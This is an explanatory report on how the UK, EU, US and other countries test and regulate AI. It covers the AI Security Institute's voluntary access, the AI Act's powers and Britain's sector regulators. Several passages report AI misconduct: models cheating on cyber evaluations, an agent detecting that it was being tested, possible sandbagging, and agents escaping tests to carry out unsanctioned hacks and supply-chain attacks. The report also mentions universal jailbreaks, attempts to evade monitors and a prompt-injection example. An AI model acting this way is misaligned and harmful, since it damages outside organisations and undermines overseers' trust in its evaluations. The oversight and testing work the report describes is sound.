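# AI oversight bodies and their powers in the UK, the EU, the US and Asia

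## What an AI oversight body does and what powers it can hold

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests artificial intelligence, checks whether companies follow rules on AI, or coordinates other bodies that do this work. Some employ engineers who test whether a new model will help with a cyberattack, while others can fine a large company billions of euros. Many were already regulating medicines, banks or broadcasting before AI came into use in those fields. Private firms and charities also test AI, sometimes with the same methods, but the term covers only public bodies.

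The newer bodies deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and its developer may sell access to thousands of other firms. The aim of overseeing these models is usually called AI safety, which the British government has taken to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, adds that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Officials therefore have to decide what to test for without agreement on these questions.

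The newer bodies began with a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union on the risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). On the second day, a smaller group backed joint work on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as supporters. China is not listed. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the summit. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) names the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries that followed the British model. None of this created a legal duty, but according to the UK government's *Chair’s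 Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants already thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing.

### Four kinds of body

A testing institute is a state body that evaluates AI models but cannot issue binding orders. AISI is the British example.

A sector regulator oversees one field, such as finance, medicines or communications, and applies its existing law to AI used in that field. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices, which can include software that analyses medical scans. The agency updated its guidance on AI as a medical device in October 2023, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a survey from an association of privacy professionals. A tool for sorting job applications is outside the agency's field, even if the company selling it also sells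 scan-analysis software.

An AI-law enforcer applies a statute written for AI. The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act's definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, treat any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

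A coordination forum is a standing group that regulators use to align their work without gaining new legal powers. One example is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four British regulators.

An authority can belong to two kinds at once. For example, an EU country may have its banking regulator enforce part of the AI Act alongside older laws on lending.

### Six powers, from guidance to fines

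A statutory power is authority that legislation gives a body to demand, order, prohibit or fine. Publishing guidance, the weakest of the six powers, needs no statute, but the other five do. The AI Act contains all of them, and the Commission has been able to use them against model companies since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as an escalating sequence.

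A regulator can issue guidance that tells companies how it interprets the law and what it considers good practice. For instance, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, updated its guidance on AI in March 2023. Companies can ignore guidance, but doing so is risky if the regulator also holds stronger powers, because the guidance is a fair indication of how it will judge them later.

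When an oversight body has the power to require information, companies have a duty to answer. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a model company for the documents that the Act makes it keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the company complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company stays responsible for it. Officials can check that the company's account of its model is complete and consistent, but they can't tell from the paperwork alone whether the model behaves as described.

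For that they need access to the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model where the documents are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, which in the Act means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. "Access" covers a wide range. At the light end is an API, the software channel through which ordinary customers send a model questions and receive answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much deeper. Officials may ask for:

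- the source code
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and amount to the model itself
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it

They may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also require the company to disable logging of their activity to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, presumably because a company that could read the test questions could prepare its model for them.

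The power to order changes lets officials act on test results. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to tell a company to meet its duties, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Reducing the risk might mean strengthening the filter against requests for help with weapons, or tightening security around the model's weights. The model can stay on sale while the company makes the changes.

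The same article also lets the Commission take the harsher step of restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. In an emergency, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it has finished, or even formally opened, an investigation. It can do this if it sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. These powers are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that such models are difficult to control after release. An order can make the developer take the file down, but it doesn't remove the copies on other people's computers.

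A fine punishes a company for what it has already done or failed to do. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is €15 million for companies that turn over up to €500 million a year, and €300 million for a company that turns over €10 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

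The ranking is approximate at the top. A withdrawal can hurt a company more than a fine, because one that earns most of its money from a single model would probably rather pay 3% of turnover than lose the European market. I put fines last because the other statutory powers depend on them. The Act uses the word "request" for nearly all of these demands, and the Commission can enforce them because Article 101 lets it fine a company that refuses to provide information, give access or carry out a measure.

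### Supervising the model and supervising its use

The AI Act calls the company that supplies a model or system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. An oversight body can supervise either one. Britain has mostly supervised use. The minister Kanishka Narayan explained in a written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AI has so many applications that the government wants the vast majority of systems "regulated at the point of use". This makes sense because the harm a wrong answer can do depends on how the system is used, and regulators know their own fields. A medicines regulator, for example, knows about drug doses, where an error can kill.

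Suppose a bank builds a customer chatbot on a general model. A customer uploads a document with a hidden instruction, and the model follows it and reveals another customer's details. The bank's supervisor orders the bank to fix the problem. The bank can block uploads or switch the chatbot off, but it can't repair the model, because it rents access through an API and has never seen the weights or the training data. A hospital and a recruitment agency that use the same model have the same flaw in their systems, and their regulators must each discover it separately. An official with authority over the model company could require it to fix the flaw once, in the model itself.

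British law currently gives large developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament. Deployers are often less powerful, have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risk. In the example, the bank would be legally liable for a defect that it could neither see nor fix.

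Some AI incidents involve no deployer. In July 2026 AI agents escaped the limits of a developer's own tests and hacked another company's platform. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers are still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A regulator that supervises only the use of AI in banks or hospitals would have had nobody to question, because no bank or hospital was using the system.

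Supervising a model doesn't remove the need to supervise how it is used. Participants at Bletchley discussed testing AI in deployment as well as in development, because some risks depend on the setting. For example, a model company cannot know that a clinic has stopped checking the model's summaries against its patients' notes.

### Three meanings of compliance

When a company says that its model "complies", it may be talking about a law, a technical standard or a promise.

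A company complies with a law by doing what the legislation requires, and it cannot opt out. A public authority judges whether the company has complied, and a court can review that judgment.

A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to do something, such as document a test or manage a security risk. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write them. Companies mostly follow standards by choice or because a customer insists, and a company that falls short may lose a certificate or a contract. Under the AI Act, the law presumes that a provider meets a requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show that it meets the requirement in another way. Unfinished standards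 can therefore delay a law. Christoph describes a proposal to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or as safety parts of regulated products. The duties would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards were ready.

At Bletchley the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but the agreement was voluntary and carried no penalty. Publicity was the sanction available. In May 2024 the Commons science committee, in a statement on Wired-Gov, called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release and to report its justification.

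Voluntary commitments can have legal consequences. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026 and Meta had not. Signatories remain subject to the Act, but the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Under Article 93, if a company offers, in talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision. If the company then breaks that commitment, the Commission can reopen any case it had closed.

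### A body that can order nothing

A public body that evaluates AI models and publishes the results counts as an oversight body under the definition used here, even if it has no authority over companies, because testing AI is enough to qualify. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is such a body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations will not designate any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for release decisions. This gives some support to the objection that oversight without authority is just research. AISI has only the first of the six powers. It examines unreleased models with the companies' consent, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that requiring companies to give access would take legislation.

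The better reason for counting such a body is that companies act on its findings. Narayan said in an April 2026 answer that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to tangible changes to models before deployment. This is the government's own account and it gives no examples, but an ordinary research group would rarely have the influence it describes.

Institutes and enforcers can both test models. The European AI Office, an enforcer, can also use outside experts to do so. Institutes and enforcers differ in what they can do when a company refuses a test or disputes the result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists three things that voluntary cooperation with AISI does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when public and company assessments of safety differ. These gaps almost exactly match the statutory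 powers to compel access, require information and order changes.

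## Government testing institutes that depend on voluntary access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. It became a permanent institute around the time of the Bletchley summit that November. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. In October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put the number of technical experts at over a hundred. They earn less than they would in the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

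The Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in early 2025. The OECD describes the change as a broader mandate, because the institute took on AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI in addition to its original safety testing. But ministers also narrowed the remit by announcing that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so cases such as a model treating job applicants unfairly fall to the equality and data protection regulators. AISI still does a good deal of work that has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. In 2026 it ran a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, and it helps to fund 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend.

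The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This is probably out of date, since by October 2026 the AI minister's speeches carried the name of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. As a directorate of either department, the institute has no founding statute, so ministers can rename it or change its remit without legislation, as they did in 2025.

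HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October ahead of the autumn Budget, promised AISI an additional £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards, more than the taskforce's entire starting budget. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

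AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Such a memorandum normally records what both sides intend to do, and neither can sue if the other stops. In May 2026 AISI agreed with Microsoft to work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand AI risks. Its staff also look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards under continuing arrangements with the two companies. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that the institute was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems.

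### One evaluation, from access to publication

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two weeks, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which reports how well the model can hack.

Such a test depends first on the kind of access the company gives. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, testers work under "deliberately permissive conditions", with the open internet available and some of the model's safety filters off. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking would keep testers from measuring the full extent of the model's hacking knowledge, and a determined attacker may get round it anyway. AISI demonstrated this in February 2026 with an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.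 Ordinary customers can't switch the filters off, so AISI needs the developer's cooperation even when a model is already on sale.

The testers then set the model short, separate problems. AISI has 95 of these in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as finding flaws in websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Many are "capture-the-flag" problems, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers can mark these easily by checking whether the model retrieved the text.

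On the expert-level problems, Mythos Preview had an average pass rate of 68.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested soon afterwards, reached 71.4%. The two companies' earlier models scored much lower, at 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two would amount to fewer than three problems even if all 95 problems had been at expert level, which is too small to say with confidence which model is better at hacking. The gain of about 20 points over the earlier models is much harder to attribute to chance.

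To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which short problems don't show, AISI uses a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model must find a way in, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on such a network. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

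The result depends heavily on how much computing the testers pay for, measured in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. The published scores are therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the model's ability than to a maximum.

The range was also easier than a real target because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model might not be able to attack a well-defended system. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon stop being useful for comparing the best models, because all of them would succeed.

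AISI then published its findings with some advice for organisations, such as installing updates, controlling who has access to systems and keeping logs.

### What two years of tests have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models repeatedly, so it can measure trends, which are probably more useful to a government than any single score. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 as its first public summary of two years of testing, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In cybersecurity, AISI measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete in four attempts out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5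 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend.

These estimates used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the largest limit in the Mythos Preview evaluation. AISI has found that raising the limit changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. The doubling times are therefore good evidence that cyber ability is growing fast, but weaker evidence of the exact rate.

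Models can also make test results unreliable. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models reached the answer by a route the test's designers did not intend. An automatic marker would count this as a pass. AISI has built software that helps its staff review records of what models did. In another experiment, it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still named AISI and identified one of the human operators. A model that can tell it is being tested could behave better than it would for a customer, or pretend to be less capable than it is.

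On 30 November 2026, AISI published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Even testers with access to every file a company owns would lack a method for showing that a much more capable model is safe.

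### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's closest counterpart. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order on AI, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Like AISI, it began without a statute of its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute remained, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI that June. The department made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and asked it to assess foreign AI systems.

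CAISI also relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes had already agreed to test models jointly, share access and exchange staff. Together they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024.

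In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) in cyber capability. AISI can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without the developer's permission, and this testing matters more as those models improve. AISI compared GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, with older closed models and found that leading open-weight models now match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

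CAISI has no power to compel developers, but unlike AISI it is part of a government that has a great deal of influence over them, mainly because most leading Western developers are American. The White House put pressure on these companies in 2026. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

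### Canada, India and Australia

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. Some of the research takes place in government laboratories and some through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that funds university scientists. The institute is closer to a research programme than to a testing service for companies.

India announced its own institute in January 2025. It is a hub linked to universities and other research bodies, and its mandate stresses tools and data suited to India's languages and social conditions. This includes much of the fairness work that the British institute gave up, since a model that treats English speakers fairly may still treat Tamil speakers unfairly.

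The Australian government announced the newest institute in November 2025. Its job is to test AI systems and advise ministers and existing regulators on risks and gaps in the law. In May 2026 the institute agreed to work with AISI on good evaluation practice and to share research findings. All three countries set up their institutes without the power to force a developer to hand over a model.

### The international network

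The institutes meet in a network that formed in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, which takes part through the Commission's AI Office. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names, and all three changes came within about a year.

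The members' main practical work is testing the same systems together. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, they tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and cybersecurity threats. The participants studied problems of method and did not try to rank the models. Institutes need to understand these problems before they can rely on one another's work. If Singapore and Britain get different scores for one model, they need to know whether the language, the token limit or the marking caused the difference. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue agreeing on good practice.

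AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. An institute that uses Inspect can rerun another's test without rebuilding it.

However, the network cannot give its members access to models, so each institute has to get it from the developers. In September 2026, one founding member asked companies to withhold new models from another.

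### Why a company would let testers in

AISI needs some things that only the companies have, such as unreleased models and the systems they use to monitor their own AI agents. It has had access to both. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in July 2026 it described its attempts to get past frontier companies' internal monitors.

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies give AISI this access because it can't punish them. An engineer can tell AISI about a flaw in a monitoring system and get help fixing it. Showing the same flaw to a regulator would mean handing over evidence, so the company's lawyers would want to check what the engineer said. The company also gets free testing from specialists who work with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens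 of vulnerabilities. The arrangement can also be quick, as the two weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and AISI's results suggest.

Aviation gives the argument some support. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots, who were reluctant to admit them to the Federal Aviation Administration because it can suspend their licences. But the FAA kept its enforcement powers, so the precedent fits a testing institute that works alongside a regulator better than one that works alone.

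Companies might also cooperate because a government test is good publicity, or because they hope that helping AISI will make a strict law less likely. If they cooperate because they fear legislation, they could lose interest once that fear fades, however much they trust the testers.

The government now depends on AI companies for gifts as well as for access, which makes it more awkward to publish something they would dislike. In the same October package that gave AISI its £120 million, the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new government AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is separate from AISI, and nothing suggests that the credits have softened a test result.

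Companies must trust AISI to handle a dangerous model safely. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Some of the AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. They could reach outside systems through the open internet connection that made the test realistic. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations install). AISI's openness should count in its favour, but companies now have a good reason to hesitate when asked to switch off a model's filters.

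### When access stopped in September 2026

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), published on 9 September. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to widen access.

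On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. An official told Politico that the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and because the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

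The administration then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the return of access. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which AISI had already been without for at least two weeks when the request became public.

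The delay matters because early access gives Britain time to prepare. If open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, Britain has about that long before anyone can download similar abilities without the safeguards. A month without access uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

A company can release a model before AISI has finished testing it. Claude Opus 5.5 was apparently released before AISI had even started. AISI can then test the public version as any other customer can, with the filters on, and publish what it finds. On 28 September, during the dispute, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had no power to make OpenAI act on this finding.

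The argument from trust does not explain these events well. Anthropic had worked with AISI for years and gave no sign of fearing punishment from it. It withheld the model while coordinating with its own government, so AISI's lack of power to punish did not help it. Supporters of the voluntary model can fairly reply that access returned within weeks and without a new law, but it returned because Washington reversed its decision, and Washington could reverse itself again.

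A British law might have helped somewhat, because the White House had made a request, and a company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a solid reason to decline it. If the request had been an order, the company would have faced opposite demands from two governments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's system, but also notes that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain's leverage would come mainly from its market, and a company could launch there late or not at all.

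A harder case, not yet seen in public, would be a developer that refuses access because its own tests went badly. Trust in AISI would not persuade it to cooperate, since it would want to avoid an honest outside test. It could release its model on schedule, and AISI could only tell the public that it had never seen the model. The voluntary system therefore gives AISI the most information about companies that are willing to be examined, which are probably not the ones that most need it.

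## Britain's reliance on existing regulators

AISI can't give a company orders, so binding power over AI in Britain rests with regulators that Parliament set up for other purposes. This was a deliberate choice. IAPP traces the preference for existing regulators back to 2018, and Rishi Sunak's Conservative government made it official policy in March 2023 with a white paper, the kind of document in which ministers set out a policy before legislating. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) lists five principles for regulators to apply in their own fields:

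- safety, which includes security and reliable performance
- transparency, so that people know when a company is using AI and can get an explanation of its results
- fairness
- accountability, with someone clearly responsible for each system
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The principles are not legally binding on regulators or companies. Ministers worried that rigid new requirements would hold companies back and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They expected to require regulators later to "have due regard" to the principles, which means regulators would have to consider them but could still decide that something else mattered more. Ministers said they would drop this plan if the system worked without it.

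The 2023 white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" ruled out a new AI regulator. Instead, a central government team would monitor the system and look for gaps between regulators. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, argued in the foreword for regulating AI at the point of use, because a chatbot that summarises a long article creates very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

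### What remains in December 2026

No government has introduced the duty. In February 2024 the Conservative government defended its "agile, sector-based approach" in its response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It accepted that legislation would probably come eventually, but would not commit to a date. Labour took power that July. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, announced 37 bills but no general regulation of AI, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026*.

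Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the technology department, which had produced the white paper. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that his AI minister, Narayan, would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary safeguards stop protecting the public. For now, the five principles are advice from a former government. But regulators still divide the work by field, each applying its own laws to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England cover finance, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. The powers of Ofcom, the medicines regulator and the competition authority vary widely.

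### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the communications regulator, gets its main powers over AI from the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other. It applies whether a person or a machine made the content. Ofcom can demand information, order a service to change how it works, and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the service.

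In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, as pornography sites must. The company ran a "nudification" site, which used AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The fine did not depend on what the tool did to the people in the photographs. Parliament addressed that five months later in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which creates an offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images.

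Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with social media and search engines in mind, so it covers only some chatbots. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users on the service, or if it searches several websites to answer a question. A chatbot that does neither, and only talks privately to one person, is mostly outside the Act. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers close part of this gap by making regulations to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, and from people using AI services to commit "priority offences", which are serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke notes that ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

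### The MHRA and medical devices

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI through the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The manufacturer of a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, declares for itself that the product meets the rules and registers it with the agency. An outside body must assess devices in higher classes. The MHRA can demand information, order a manufacturer to comply, suspend sales, have a dangerous product recalled, and prosecute.

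In 2026 the agency issued guidance on ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that a product is not a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. Doctors and hospitals that use such a product must work out for themselves how to use it safely. This is a reasonable place to draw the line because a clinician can correct a bad summary, although a busy one may not notice that the software has left out a symptom.

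The MHRA thinks its rules need changing. In September 2025 it set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, led by NHS doctors, which took evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported a year later. The commission found that many manufacturers had declared their AI products Class I, so nobody outside the company had assessed them before sale. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and fines for manufacturers that break the law. A single check before sale works less well for software that is updated every month than for a hip implant. According to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission also wants new models to start under close supervision and monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use.

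HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's open call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The call received 761 responses and probably attracted people who already wanted change. The government has promised a formal response to the commission's recommendations, and the existing rules apply until it acts on them.

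### The CMA, consumers and digital markets

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) two sets of powers over AI companies. Neither set refers to medicine or model safety.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act against unfair commercial practices, such as misleading claims about a product. An obvious example would be selling an "AI lawyer" that cannot properly draft a contract. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without first persuading a court. It can fine the company up to 10% of worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers.

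The digital markets powers apply only to the largest companies. If the CMA finds that a company has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, it can give the company "strategic market status" for five years and set rules for its conduct. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search. The decision covers AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above search results, but not Google's Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their articles out of the summaries without disappearing from ordinary search. This is a substantial intervention in an AI product, but its purpose is fair dealing between Google and the businesses that depend on it, and it would not require the summaries to be accurate.

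### Sandboxes and the Regulating for Growth Bill

Ministers have put more effort into relaxing existing rules for AI than into writing new ones. Their main tool is the regulatory sandbox, which the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) defines as a supervised, time-limited trial in which some legal requirements are changed or suspended. A weaker kind, the advisory sandbox, only gives companies guidance on existing rules. Since 2024, the MHRA has run a similar scheme for AI medical devices, called AI Airlock.

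In a full sandbox, the government identifies a law that blocks a product and legislates to relax it for the trial. Companies then apply to take part and agree the scope and safeguards. They test the product on the live market while officials monitor the trial and can pause or stop it. If the results are good, ministers can ask Parliament to make the change permanent. The government's example for AI is the AI Growth Lab, announced in October 2025, which would bring several regulators together for trials of products that fall under more than one of them.

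Ministers can't do this on a general basis until an Act of Parliament gives them the power, as the Regulating for Growth Bill would. The bill appeared in the King's Speech in May 2026. In September the chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). On 25 November, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as proposed.

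The bill could help, for example, a company whose delivery robot is subject to a law written without robots in mind, since a sandbox trial would show whether the law protects anyone. IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI Growth Labs proposal* points out that the trials would test the rules as much as the products. The risk is that ministers would relax the rules through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines much less closely than a bill and can't normally amend. Sandboxes also can't supply missing rules, since officials can only lift existing requirements.

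### Expertise against gaps

The best argument for the British design is that existing regulators know their fields. To write its guidance on voice tools, the MHRA had to understand what clinicians do with a draft letter, and a new AI regulator would have had to learn this or ask the MHRA. The design also gave Britain enforceable rules without waiting for an AI statute. Ofcom and the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, compared with 3% for an AI model provider under the EU's AI Act. In May 2024 the Commons science committee said the sectoral approach was right, though with reservations, according to WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

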